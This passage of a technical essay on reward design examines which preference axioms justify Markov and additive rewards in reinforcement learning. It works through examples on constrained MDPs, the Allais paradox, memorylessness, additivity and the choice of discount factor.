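The last column is also the same for 2A and 2B, so it cancels, and preferring 2B implies the opposite of what the first choice implied. A utility function could represent ordinary caution about money, but it can't represent this pattern.

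Allais thought the pattern was reasonable. Certainty is a property of the whole row, so an objective that scores each ticket separately and adds up the scores can't account for it. Savage chose this way at first, then reversed one of his choices after arranging the prizes by ticket number. *On rereading Savage* similarly uses the paradox to show what the axioms imply rather than to dismiss them.

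The pattern also makes it hard to stick to a plan. Suppose that, after making both choices, a person learns that the ticket is somewhere between 1 and 34. In both problems, they now choose between $24,000 for certain and a 33 in 34 chance of $27,000. Whichever they prefer, they will want to reverse one of their earlier choices. The Bellman equation rules out such reversals, because the value of a state does not depend on what would have happened in scenarios that are no longer possible.

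Another response is to describe the outcomes more fully. Someone who draws ticket 34 after choosing 1B gave up a certain $24,000, and may find that worse than winning nothing in a gamble that was always likely to fail. If so, the two ways of winning nothing are different outcomes, and the choices no longer conflict with the independence axiom. This response is reasonable if the regret is real and matters to the designer. But if every difference in what might have happened counts as a new outcome, the axiom no longer rules out any pattern of choices.

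For someone writing a reward by hand, the case for independence seems stronger than the case against. The designer has time to study the table, and a robot doesn't feel regret, so the reward needn't protect it from any. Bowling and colleagues also separate the goals people would state from how they pursue them, so experiments on human choices don't refute the axiom as a standard for goals. Those experiments matter much more when the reward is learned from human choices between gambles, because the data will contain the Allais pattern and no utility function will fit it.

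### A constraint on an average

In a *constrained* MDP, the agent maximises the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected totals of other rewards above set minimums. Many engineering problems fit this form naturally, such as making a car fast but safe. Bowling and colleagues show that this kind of objective can violate both independence and continuity.

In their example, the agent chooses L or R twice. The main reward totals 1 for LL and RL, and 0 for LR and RR. A second reward, which we can treat as a safety score, totals +1 for RR and −1 for every other trajectory. The designer wants an expected safety score of at least 0. Any lottery that meets this requirement is better than any that doesn't, and among those that meet it, the one with the higher expected main reward is better.

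| Lottery | Expected main reward | Expected safety score | Meets the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$: RL or RR with equal probability | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| $B$: LL for certain | 1 | −1 | No |
| Equal mixture of $A$ and RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Equal mixture of $B$ and RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

The designer prefers $A$ to $B$, but after mixing each with RR, prefers the mixture that contains $B$. RR is safer than it needs to be, and in the average its excess safety makes up for LL's shortfall. Whether LL is acceptable in one scenario therefore depends on what happens in the others, which independence forbids.

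To test continuity, we need a best, a middle and a worst lottery. We can use $A$ as the best, an equal chance of LR or RR as the middle, since it meets the floor with an expected main reward of 0, and LL as the worst. (Bowling and colleagues use RR as the worst, but that must be a slip, because RR meets the floor.) A mixture of $A$ and LL with any chance of LL, however small, has a negative expected safety score, so it is worse than the middle lottery. With no chance of LL, the mixture is just $A$, which is better than the middle lottery. No mixture is exactly as good as the middle lottery, so continuity fails.

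*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) had already shown that constrained MDPs don't reduce to ordinary ones. In its example, an agent starts either in a left state, where it can stay or move right, or in a right state, where it can only stay. Staying on the left earns 0 on both the main reward and the constrained reward, and staying on the right earns 1 on both. Moving from left to right earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained one. The constrained reward has a floor of 0, and only rewards from the first step count.

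If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8, always staying there gives an expected main reward of 0.2. Always moving gives 1 but breaks the constraint, because the expected second reward is −0.6. The best policy moves with probability 0.25, which gives an expected main reward of 0.4 and an expected second reward of 0. If the probability of starting on the left is 0.6 instead, the best policy moves with probability 2/3. So the best policy for an agent on the left depends on how likely it was to have started on the right.

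If we combine the two rewards into one, with a fixed weight on the constrained reward, no weight singles out the right mixture of moving and staying. Moving then earns 1 minus the weight, so the agent should always move if the weight is below 1 and always stay if it is above 1. At exactly 1, every policy ties, including those that break the constraint. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) extends the point to a wider class of goals, in which the score is a convex function of how often the agent ends up in each situation. It shows that no reward that stays fixed over time can express this class.

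Szepesvári's remedy is to keep adjusting the weight during training, raising it when the policy breaks the constraint and lowering it otherwise. The policy has to change more slowly than the weight. In a small simulation with the speeds reversed, as in most published methods, the policy kept swinging between its extremes. Even when training works, the resulting policy may be hard to defend, since the designer has to explain why it chooses at random what a customer sees or what a car does.

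Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for anyone who starts with such constraints. Bowling and colleagues conclude that the constraints don't always fit their notion of "goals and purposes", which is true but follows from how they define goals. It seems more useful to ask whether all the scenarios in the average happen. If a regulator caps the average number of accidents in a large fleet, the good runs offset the bad ones. The designer can then treat a month of the whole fleet's work as one trajectory, and preferences over lotteries of such months can satisfy independence. If there is only one run, a safe trajectory that might have happened doesn't offset the harm from a dangerous one that did, so a limit on each run's total would make more sense. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) handles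 constraints on returns by adding a *stock*, a running record of the reward received so far, to the state.

### Worst cases and unacceptable losses

Designers who would rather not average returns can maximise the worst possible return instead. This rule ranks a certain 10 above a certain 5. But if both options come with a 1% chance of 0 instead, it ranks them equally, because the worst return is 0 in both cases. This violates independence. The rule also violates continuity, because any chance of 0, however small, makes a gamble on 10 rank below a certain 5. Baccelli and Hartmann note a similar weakness in a more general worst-case rule, which considers several possible sets of probabilities and uses the least favourable one. That rule never ranks a policy lower for doing better in some scenarios and no worse in the rest, but it can fail to rank the policy higher, even when those scenarios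 matter. Milder rules, such as conditional value-at-risk, average over the worst few percent of returns.

Worst-case rules are most appealing when nobody knows the probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg's paradox, which *On rereading Savage* also discusses, concerns such a case. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". Within each pair, yellow pays the same whichever bet they choose, so these preferences violate P2. A designer with similar preferences about a robot's unknown environment can't represent them by averaging over any single set of probabilities.

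"No loss is acceptable" is a different kind of goal. Szepesvári writes it as a constraint, with a reward of −1 in forbidden states, 0 everywhere else and a floor of 0. No run can earn a positive score to offset a loss, so the policy must have no chance at all of entering a forbidden state. (Szepesvári sets the discount factor for this reward to 0, which would count only the first step. Any positive factor covers the whole run.)

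If every policy carries some risk, this constraint rules them all out and gives no guidance. A designer could instead rank lotteries by the probability of a loss and use the ordinary reward only to break ties. This ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, and violates only continuity. Bowling and colleagues mention that Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 to obtain utilities with several dimensions. This ranking needs two dimensions, with the second compared only when the first is tied.

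Defenders of continuity reply that people who state such goals don't mean them. A robot that followed this ranking would give up any number of deliveries to reduce the chance of an injury from two in a billion to one in a billion, and would probably never leave the depot. The designers themselves accept a small risk of death for a day's pay when they drive to work. On this view, "no loss is acceptable" is a careless way to say that the loss is very bad. Suppose staying in the depot has a utility of 0 and a successful delivery has a utility of 1. If the designer would accept up to a one-in-a-million chance of injury per delivery, then an injury has a utility of about −1,000,000.

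This reply seems right about what most people want, but it doesn't show that the stricter ranking is incoherent. The designer can test it by naming a tiny probability and asking whether they would refuse. The question doesn't arise when the designer can block a dangerous action outright. Szepesvári describes a safety filter that changes a policy's actions before they reach the environment. The designer can then maximise an ordinary expected reward over whatever the filter lets through.

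## Justifying the sum across time steps

If a reward may depend on the whole past, the change in utility at each step will always do. Write $u$ for the utility and $h_t$ for the first $t$ steps of a run, with $u(h_0) = 0$ for the empty run. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u(h_t) - u(h_{t-1})\big] = u(h_T) - u(h_0) = u(h_T),$$

because everything in between cancels. The reward hypothesis is therefore trivially true under the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, as Bowling and colleagues point out.

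But such a reward saves no work, because each of the trillion 20-step trajectories in the earlier example may need its own number. With 100 states, two actions and two chance outcomes, a Markov reward needs only 400 numbers, one for each combination. The important question is when 400 numbers are enough.

### Memorylessness leaves a reward and a multiplier

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh answer with a ladder of axioms, each stronger than the one before. The lowest rung is memorylessness. Let $\tau$ be any run that ends in state $s$, let $L$ and $M$ be any lotteries over what happens from $s$ onwards, and let a dot join a run to its continuation. Then

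$$\tau \cdot L \succsim \tau \cdot M \iff L \succsim M.$$

Suppose a walker reaches a village by the coast path or the road, then spends the afternoon in the museum or the café. A memoryless walker who prefers the museum after taking the road also prefers it after taking the coast path. This also holds for gambles, such as setting off for a museum that may be shut.

The form of the utility follows quickly. Take a step $t$ that leads to $s$. The utilities $u(L)$ represent the walker's preferences between lotteries from $s$ onwards. By memorylessness, so do the utilities $u(t \cdot L)$. Two sets of utilities that represent the same preferences between lotteries can differ only in their zero and their unit, so

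$$u(t \cdot L) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(L), \qquad m(t) > 0.$$

Each step has a reward $r$ and a *multiplier* $m$, which scales all later rewards. A three-step run is worth $r_1 + m_1 r_2 + m_1 m_2 r_3$. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call this an *affine* reward. Specifying it takes 800 numbers in the example above.

The multiplier is the factor by which the past scales later rewards. Suppose the coast path has a reward of 3 and a multiplier of 0.1, because it leaves the walker too tired to enjoy much afterwards, while the road has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 1. The museum is worth 10 and the café 5. The coast path followed by the museum is then worth 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4, while the road followed by the café is worth 2 + 1 × 5 = 7. Memorylessness allows the better walk followed by the better afternoon to be worth less than the two worse options together.

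It is also all the Bellman equation requires. In each state, the agent can compare actions by the reward plus the multiplier times the value of the next state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that if the utilities of infinite runs converge, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. Easier computation is therefore not a reason to go further up the ladder.

They argue for memorylessness by analogy: if the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it should also contain everything relevant to comparing futures. I don't think this follows, because prediction and evaluation can need different information. A museum's layout and crowds may not depend on which rooms a visitor has already seen, but which room the visitor should see next does. The axiom is better read as a condition on the state. Pitis shows how to satisfy it by construction, treating two pasts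 as the same state only if they end in the same place and lead to the same ranking of future policies. This may require infinitely many states.

Pitis had derived the same formula in 2019 from a different kind of preference. A trajectory records only what happened. If the agent risked entering a dangerous area but got lucky, the trajectory doesn't show how it would have behaved there, so it is unclear whether to judge the run by its outcome or by the quality of its decisions. Pitis instead ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy. The main axiom, *dynamic consistency*, requires the agent's preference between two plans to be the same just before and just after it takes the action that precedes them. Two such different starting points both lead to a reward and a multiplier, which is some evidence that the form doesn't depend on the details.

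### The additivity axiom removes the multiplier

For a plain sum, the past must not change which future is preferred or how strongly. The *additivity axiom* expresses this with gambles. Suppose one gamble gives $\tau_1 \cdot L$ with probability $p$ and $N$ otherwise, and another gives $\tau_1 \cdot M$ with probability $p$ and $K$ otherwise. Under the axiom, replacing $\tau_1$ in both gambles with any other past $\tau_2$ that ends in the same state never changes which gamble is preferred. $N$ and $K$ stay fixed, so they can be used to measure how strongly $L$ is preferred to $M$. If $L$ beats $M$ by enough to make up for getting $N$ instead of $K$, it must do so after every such past.

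The proof that $m = 1$ takes four lines. Write $\varnothing$ for the empty trajectory, where nothing happens and the utility is 0, and let $\tau$ be any continuation with a utility other than 0. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\tfrac12 \tau + \tfrac12 \varnothing &\sim \tfrac12 \varnothing + \tfrac12 \tau \\
\tfrac12 (t \cdot \tau) + \tfrac12 \varnothing &\sim \tfrac12 t + \tfrac12 \tau \\
r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau) &= r(t) + u(\tau) \\
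m(t) &= 1.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line compares a gamble with itself. The second puts the step $t$ in front of the first item on each side, which the axiom allows. The third takes utilities and doubles them.

The second line is also a test. Suppose a step has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 0.5, and the continuation is worth 10. Together, the step and the continuation are worth 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.

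| Gamble, with equal chances | Value with multiplier 0.5 | Value with multiplier 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step then continuation, or nothing | (7 + 0) / 2 = 3.5 | (12 + 0) / 2 = 6 |
| Step alone, or continuation alone | (2 + 10) / 2 = 6 | (2 + 10) / 2 = 6 |

Someone with these utilities strictly prefers the second gamble. In an undiscounted sum, both gambles are worth half the step's reward plus half the continuation's, whatever those rewards are, so no undiscounted sum can represent this preference.

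"Continuation alone" means a run that starts in the later state. The designer can start a run anywhere, but as Pitis notes, an agent inside an environment only chooses between futures that start where it is. One can object that the test therefore includes a choice no agent ever faces, but the question still makes sense for the designer, whose preferences the reward has to reproduce.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also mention an axiom, from Richard Meyer's earlier work on utility over time, that can replace additivity if memorylessness holds. Suppose two pasts, $a$ and $b$, end in the same state, and two futures, $x$ and $y$, start there. The axiom requires an equal chance of $a \cdot x$ or $b \cdot y$ to be as good as an equal chance of $a \cdot y$ or $b \cdot x$. Swapping the second-step rewards in the coin grid was a swap of this kind, and the cautious person was not indifferent to it. With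 the utilities used earlier, getting 6 instead of 2 at the second step adds 0.2 to utility after a first reward of 4, and 0.6 after a first reward of 0. The person prefers 6 to 2 in both cases, so the caution is compatible with memorylessness, but the gain is three times as large after 0, which violates additivity.

Additivity also rules out ordinary discounting, because a discount factor of 0.9 multiplies later rewards by 0.9. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh get around this by letting the run end at random. If a step gives a reward of 2 and then ends the run half of the time, a continuation worth 10 adds 5 on average, and the total is again 7 without any multiplier. A designer who finds that a step reduces the value of what follows should check whether it only makes the rest less likely to happen. If so, the effect belongs in the transition probabilities, and the rewards can still be a plain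 sum.

The top rung, *path-obliviousness*, is for goals where only the result matters. If every state is reachable from some common start, there is a function $\phi$ such that a run from $s$ to $s'$ has the utility

$$u = \phi(s') - \phi(s).$$

Like the reward at the start of this section, this reward is the change in a running score, but the score now depends only on the state. Chess and freestyle swimming meet this condition, but figure skating and diving don't, because the judges score the whole performance. Under this condition, the rewards over any loop back to the same state must sum to 0, so the maze reward of −1 per step fails unless the state includes a clock.

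### Temporal indifference and the Markov reward theorem

Bowling and colleagues wanted one axiom to cover plain sums, discounted sums and tasks that end. They start from the fact that preferences between gambles can express *how much* better one thing is than another. If $A$ beats $B$ by $\alpha$ times as much as $C$ beats $D$, then $u(A) + \alpha u(D) = u(B) + \alpha u(C)$. Dividing by $1 + \alpha$ turns both sides into expected utilities, so the claim becomes an indifference between two gambles. Their axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, applies this to a step $t$ placed in front of any two lotteries $A$ and $B$:

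$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

The step multiplies the gap between $A$ and $B$ by $\gamma(t)$. If $\gamma(t) = 1$, the two probabilities are equal, and someone who faces an even chance of a good history or a bad one doesn't care which of them the step delays.

The step that failed the additivity test passes this one with $\gamma(t) = 0.5$. The probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3. Two thirds of 7 plus one third of 0 is 14/3, and two thirds of 2 plus one third of 10 is also 14/3.

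The *Markov reward theorem* is that preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, both depending only on the current step, such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

and the preferred lottery is always the one with the higher expected $u$. The rewards are unique up to a positive scale factor. To prove it in one direction, set $u(\varnothing) = 0$, call the utility of the single step $r(t)$, and put $\varnothing$ in place of $B$ in the axiom. The formula drops out. In the other direction, $u(t \cdot h) - \gamma(t)u(h)$ equals $r(t)$ for every history $h$, and equating it for two histories gives the axiom back.

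The proof is short because the axiom is nearly the formula itself, written in terms of gambles. The axiom therefore gives little independent reason to accept a Markov reward. Memorylessness is easier to judge on its own merits. Temporal indifference is more useful as a test, and it shows that the discount is part of the goal, already fixed by whoever has the preferences.

| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility | What the past can change |
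|---|---|---|
| None | One number per trajectory | The ranking of futures and the stakes |
| Memorylessness | $r + m\,u(\text{rest})$, with $m > 0$ | The stakes |
| Temporal γ-indifference | $r + \gamma\,u(\text{rest})$, with $0 \le \gamma \le 1$ | The stakes, but it can't raise them |
| The same, with one fixed $\gamma$ | $r + \gamma\,u(\text{rest})$ | The stakes, by the same factor at every step |
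| Additivity | $r + u(\text{rest})$ | Neither |
| Path-obliviousness | $\phi(\text{end}) - \phi(\text{start})$ | Neither, and the route doesn't matter |

Bowling and colleagues prove that additivity is equivalent to temporal indifference with $\gamma(t) = 1$ for all $t$, and that memorylessness is equivalent to temporal indifference with any nonnegative $\gamma(t)$. The second equivalence needs a small correction. A factor of exactly 0, as when a game ends, makes all futures tie even if they didn't tie before, which violates memorylessness as originally stated. The proof by Bowling and colleagues assumes a positive factor. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, repair the axiom by allowing two kinds of step. After an ordinary step the ranking of futures is unchanged, and after a *terminal* step all futures tie. For the row with one fixed discount, Ávila Pires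 and colleagues use a version of temporal indifference in which the same factor must hold for every step.

There is more disagreement about multipliers above 1, which memorylessness allows and the Markov reward theorem doesn't. The usual argument against them is that a step with a multiplier of 1.5 could be repeated forever. Each repetition would make the stakes of whatever follows 1.5 times as high, so utilities would grow without limit. Pitis replies that many steps can't be repeated. A chess program never has to evaluate a game in which White plays the same pawn move every turn. A single step may raise the stakes as long as later steps eventually bring them down again. This seems right, since someone could reasonably think that the years after the birth of a child matter more than the same years would have mattered otherwise, without having incoherent preferences.

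The theorem covers finite histories, so comparing policies that run forever needs another assumption. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step on, its expected total is always at least as high. This works for average reward too, since a policy with a higher average eventually has a higher total and stays ahead. But for some pairs, neither policy stays ahead. If one policy earns 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ... and another earns 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ..., the first is ahead after every odd step and the second after every even one. Abel and Ho call the assumption natural but only one choice among several. Pitis instead requires that what happens in the far future eventually stop mattering, which rules out undiscounted totals like these.

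### What survives without continuity

Accepting these axioms for all goals excludes some goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* lists two kinds: those with incomparable parts, where the person can't rank the options, and those with incommensurable parts, where no amount of one good makes up for another. Shakerinava and colleagues show that rewards can still be summed over time without continuity, the axiom that goals of the second kind violate. The reward is then a list of numbers, compared in order of priority, and the multiplier is a matrix.

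Their main case is the ranking from the previous section that puts the probability of disaster first and uses the ordinary reward only to break ties. The first score is minus that probability, and the second is the expected ordinary utility, with disasters counted as 0. Suppose a safe step has an ordinary reward of 4, and the continuation has a 10% chance of disaster and is otherwise worth 10. The continuation scores (−0.1, 9). Adding the step gives (−0.1, 0.9 × 4 + 9) = (−0.1, 12.6), because the 4 counts only in runs that end without disaster.

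They prove that the best policy in such a problem need not randomise and can depend only on the current state, unlike the best policy under a constraint on an average. The proof assumes that the multipliers on each score are below 1, so it doesn't cover their own safety score, which has a multiplier of 1 because a disaster is equally bad whenever it happens. With a deadline, one can still find the best policy by working backwards from the last step.

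### Constructing the rewards from preferences

Bowling and colleagues also describe an algorithm that turns preferences into rewards and discounts. It works as follows.

1. List every possible step, every step taken twice in a row, and the empty history.
2. Sort the list by asking which of two items is better.
3. Use a binary search to find each item's break-even odds between the best and the worst items, as for the late delivery in the previous section.
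4. Subtract the empty history's number from all the others to get utilities. The reward is $r(t) = u(t)$, and since $u(t \cdot t) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,r(t)$, the discount is $\gamma(t) = u(t \cdot t)/u(t) - 1$.

If the break-even odds are 0.4 for the empty history, 0.6 for a step and 0.7 for the same step taken twice, the utilities are 0, 0.2 and 0.3. The step's reward is 0.2 and the discount is 0.3 / 0.2 − 1 = 0.5.

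With 400 possible steps, the list has about 800 items. Sorting it takes around 7,000 comparisons, and placing each item to within one percentage point takes about seven more questions, so the procedure needs over 12,000 answers. That is far fewer than a trillion trajectories, but too many for one person to answer carefully. The discount is also sensitive to small changes in the answers. If the person had given 0.72 instead of 0.70 for the repeated step, the discount would have been 0.6.

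The formula fails for any step with a reward of 0, which includes nearly every step in tasks with sparse rewards. It also requires the person to judge repetitions that may be impossible, such as picking up the same key twice. We can avoid both problems by replacing the repetition with any history $h$ that can follow the step and has nonzero utility. The theorem then gives $\gamma(t) = [u(t \cdot h) - u(t)]/u(h)$.

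### Why the older theorems were not enough

Economists had axioms for additive utility long before this. Gérard Debreu proved the central theorem in 1959, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (online edition 2013). Applied to time, it assumes that at least three steps matter, that preferences are continuous, and that what happens at any group of steps can be ranked without knowing what happens at the others. A sum with one term per step then represents the preferences. The argument from separability for the sum across scenarios uses the same mathematics, applied to the rows of the grid instead of the columns.

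The theorem is about outcomes that are certain, and a sum that ranks those correctly can still rank gambles wrongly. If a person's utility is $1 - 2^{-x}$, where $x$ is the total reward, they rank all certain runs by their totals. But they prefer a certain total of 1, which has a utility of 0.5, to an even chance of 3 or 0, which has an expected total of 1.5 but an expected utility of only 0.4375. (This utility is memoryless, since a step that adds 1 to the total has an affine reward of 0.5 and a multiplier of 0.5.) In the 1960s Peter Fishburn found when a sum also works for gambles. If the outcomes at different steps can combine freely, utility is a sum exactly when a person cares only about the odds at each step, and not about which outcomes occur together.

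*Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) shows that a few simple postulates about infinite streams of consumption imply a preference for having good things sooner, at least for broad classes of streams. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) restates the theory with two main axioms. *Initial-tradeoff independence* means that trade-offs between today and tomorrow don't depend on what comes later. *Stationarity* means that if two streams begin with the same consumption, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier doesn't change which stream is better. Together with technical conditions, these axioms give a discounted sum with a constant factor. Only the first two periods need to be separable from the rest, because stationarity extends this to later periods.

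Bleichrodt and colleagues also remove an unintended restriction in Koopmans's axioms, which applied to every possible stream and so forced utility to be bounded. Without a bound, the discounted sum can be infinite. For example, if the discount factor is 0.5 and utilities grow as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each period contributes 1. Bleichrodt and colleagues instead restrict the theory to streams where a sufficiently distant future can't overturn a preference. These are essentially the streams with a finite discounted sum.

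Stationarity is close to memorylessness but applies to certain streams. Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, extended the theory to lotteries and found much of the ladder decades before reinforcement learning researchers did. If past consumption never affects how a person ranks future gambles, the utility of a stream is

$$U(c_0, c_1, \dots) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} v(c_t)\, \exp\!\Big(-\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} w(c_k)\Big), \qquad w > 0.$$

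Here $v(c)$ is a reward and $e^{-w(c)}$ is a multiplier that is always below 1. If, in addition, later consumption never affects how the person ranks gambles over the first two periods, the multiplier is the same constant at every step. The additivity axiom requires that constant to be 1, because the axiom also applies to comparisons between runs that contain a step and runs that lack it.

These results don't transfer directly to trajectories, because they assume that any consumption today can precede any consumption tomorrow. In a maze, each step has to start where the last one ended. A 5 by 5 grid with four moves per cell has 100 possible steps and so a million sequences of three steps, but only 1,600 of those sequences can occur. To apply Debreu's condition to the second step, we would fix the first and third and compare alternatives for the second. But once those two are fixed, almost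 always only one move connects them, leaving no alternatives to compare.

Chateauneuf and Wakker (1993), in *From local to global additive representation*, relaxed the requirement of free combination by extending Debreu's result to open, connected subsets of the full set of combinations. The runs of a maze are separate points, so this extension doesn't help either. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh therefore use stronger axioms about exchanging whole pasts that end in the same state, so that every run they compare is possible. Bowling and colleagues instead ask for preferences over all sequences of observations and actions, including those that no environment would allow. The resulting reward doesn't depend on the environment, but the designer must have preferences over impossible runs.

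### Everyday goals that fail

Many ordinary goals violate memorylessness if the state describes only the present situation. For example, someone who wants variety in their dinners may want curry tonight if they had pasta last night, and pasta if they had curry. Scoring the two dishes separately can't produce this preference, for the same reason that no reward could make Alice's agent act differently in two states.

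A sum across time steps doesn't work when the goal is to complete a set, because the parts are worth little on their own. Suppose a robot gathers parts for furniture, and a matching pair of brackets is worth 10, a single bracket is worth nothing and a spare bolt is worth 3. At its last step, the robot should take the bolt if it has no bracket in the box, but the other bracket if it already has one. A multiplier can't fix this, because it scales both options and leaves their ranking the same.

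The affine formula can't represent a preference for not repeating a mistake. Avoiding the mistake is better in any case, and a first mistake only raises the stakes of later ones, but the formula's multiplier scales everything that follows. Suppose a courier's first mislabelled parcel has a reward of −1 and any later one has a reward of −5. A multiplier of 5 after the first mistake gives the second the right reward, 5 × (−1) = −5. Now consider a rushed shift that brings in 3 and includes one mislabelled parcel. For a courier with a clean record, the shift is worth 3 − 1 = 2, which is better than staying at home for 0. After an earlier mistake, it is worth 3 − 5 = −2, so staying at home is better. The affine formula would value it at 5 × 2 = 10 and still favour the shift.

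A sum of rewards across time steps can express these goals if the state also includes last night's dinner, the contents of the box or a record of earlier mistakes. How much this increases the number of states varies a lot. Recording whether one earlier mistake happened doubles the number, while recording which of ten items are in the box multiplies it by 1,024.

A less obvious failure comes from adding objectives that each satisfy memorylessness. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) deals with objectives that have different discounts. Suppose a manager's objective has no discount, a customer's has a discount factor of 0.5, and the company wants to maximise their sum. Option X gives the manager 3, and option Y gives the customer 4. If the choice takes effect now, Y is better by 4 to 3. If it takes effect one step later,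 Y adds only 2 to the sum, so X is better. Putting a neutral step before both options reverses their order, which violates memorylessness. A company that recalculates the sum from scratch every day will plan to do X tomorrow, then do Y when tomorrow comes. To keep to the plan, it has to remember how far the customer's weight has already fallen.

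## Choosing the discount and checking what it says about risky delays

In the company example, both discounts were given, but a designer usually has to choose a discount, and the choice can determine which policy is best. Suppose a robot can either collect a reward of 12 immediately and nothing afterwards, or spend five steps building a machine that then yields 2 per step.

| Objective | Take 12 now | Build the machine |
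|---|---|---|
| No discount, run ends after 10 steps | 12 | 10 |
| No discount, run ends after 20 steps | 12 | 30 |
| Constant factor of 0.90, no end | 12 | 11.8 |
| Constant factor of 0.91, no end | 12 | 13.9 |
| Factor of 0.8 while building and 0.95 afterwards, no end | 12 | 13.1 |
| Average reward per step, no end | 0 | 2 |

A plain sum is the natural choice when the task has a real deadline. If the designer invents a deadline, the robot will treat it as real and stop building things shortly before it.

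A constant discount factor removes the need for a deadline, but the result can be sensitive to the factor's exact value. Pitis notes that raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 makes a constant stream of rewards over 10% more valuable. The factor also depends on the length of a step. An interest rate of 5% a year gives a factor of 0.952 for yearly steps and 0.996 for monthly ones, so an engineer who shortens the steps but keeps the old factor makes the agent much more impatient.

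Average reward avoids these choices, but it ignores early differences, so the robot would build the machine even if the immediate reward were 12 million. Average reward suits a task that runs for a very long time and whose early losses don't matter. As the discount factor approaches 1, the discounted total multiplied by one minus the factor approaches the average reward. For the machine, this product is 1.18 at a factor of 0.9 and 1.90 at 0.99.

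### A walker whom no constant factor fits

Pitis argues that some reasonable preferences require the discount factor to depend on the step. In one example, someone walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path, and can move down one level at a time but can't climb back up.

| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the low path forever | 100 |
| Stay on the middle path forever | 0 |
| Stay on the high path forever | 50 |
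| From the middle, step down at once | 80 |
| From the middle, wait one step, then step down | 70 |
| From the high path, step down twice at once | 70 |
| From the high path, wait one step, then step down twice | 60 |

With a constant factor of 0.9, the reward for a step along the middle path must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, and the reward for a step along the high path must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Staying on the middle path forever is then worth −20 and staying on the high path −30. Both values are wrong, and so is their order. Other factors don't help, because the middle reward exceeds the high one by

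$$(70 - 80\gamma) - (60 - 70\gamma) = 10(1-\gamma) > 0.$$

A discount factor that depends on the step fits every number in the table. A step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, so waiting one step is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 and staying forever is worth 50. A step along the middle path has a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875.

These utilities satisfy Pitis's seven axioms, which include the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency. Another axiom ranks two policies equally if they produce the same behaviour from the starting state. The last requires that, as $n$ grows, following a policy for $n$ steps and then switching to another become as good as never switching. Every problem with a constant factor below 1 satisfies the axioms, but the axioms imply only the reward and multiplier of the previous section, and the multiplier need not be constant.

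In one variation, the high path has a factor of 1.2, and a walker who tries to stay on it trips half of the time and slides to the middle path, from which the best plan is worth 80. The utility $U$ of trying to stay on the high path satisfies $U = 25 + 1.2\,(0.5U + 0.5 \times 80)$, so $U = 182.5$. The total would be infinite for a walker who never tripped, but never tripping has probability 0.

Pitis also proves a result that seems to rescue the constant factor. Write $U^*(s,a)$ for the utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $U^*(s')$ for the best utility available from the next state. For any constant factor below 1, the reward

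$$R(s,a) = U^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[U^*(s')]$$

gives a problem with the same optimal policy and the same optimal values, and no other reward does. The −2 and −3 above are rewards of this kind. They correctly tell the walker to step down at once.

These rewards are much less reliable for a walker who has not yet discovered the low path. They assign −20 to stepping down from the high path and then staying on the middle one, and −30 to staying high, but the true utilities are −2 and 50, respectively. Pitis shows that the loss in true utility is a linear function of the loss in the constant-factor problem, but that function can reverse the order of two imperfect policies. Specifying the rewards also requires $U^*$, and finding it means solving the original problem first. The result is therefore more useful for explaining an optimal agent's behaviour than for training one.

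### The discount as a chance that the run ends

A factor below 1 doesn't have to express impatience. Suppose that after every step there is a 10% chance that the run ends. The agent reaches step $t$ with probability $0.9^{t-1}$, so the expected undiscounted total is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t\Big] = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 0.9^{\,t-1}\, r_t,$$

where $N$ is the random number of steps and $r_t$ is the expected reward at step $t$ if the run gets that far. A plain sum with a 10% *hazard*, or chance of ending per step, ranks policies exactly as a sum with a discount factor of 0.9 does. This is one link between time and risk that an additive reward represents correctly.

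The hazard can differ between steps, as with the earlier step that ended the run half the time. A hazard of this kind could explain the high path's factor of 0.5, but not a factor of 1.2, because a probability can't exceed 1.

An engineer can easily count the same hazard twice. If the simulator already ends 10% of the remaining runs at each step and the objective also applies a factor of 0.9 to account for that hazard, the effective discount factor is 0.81 per step.

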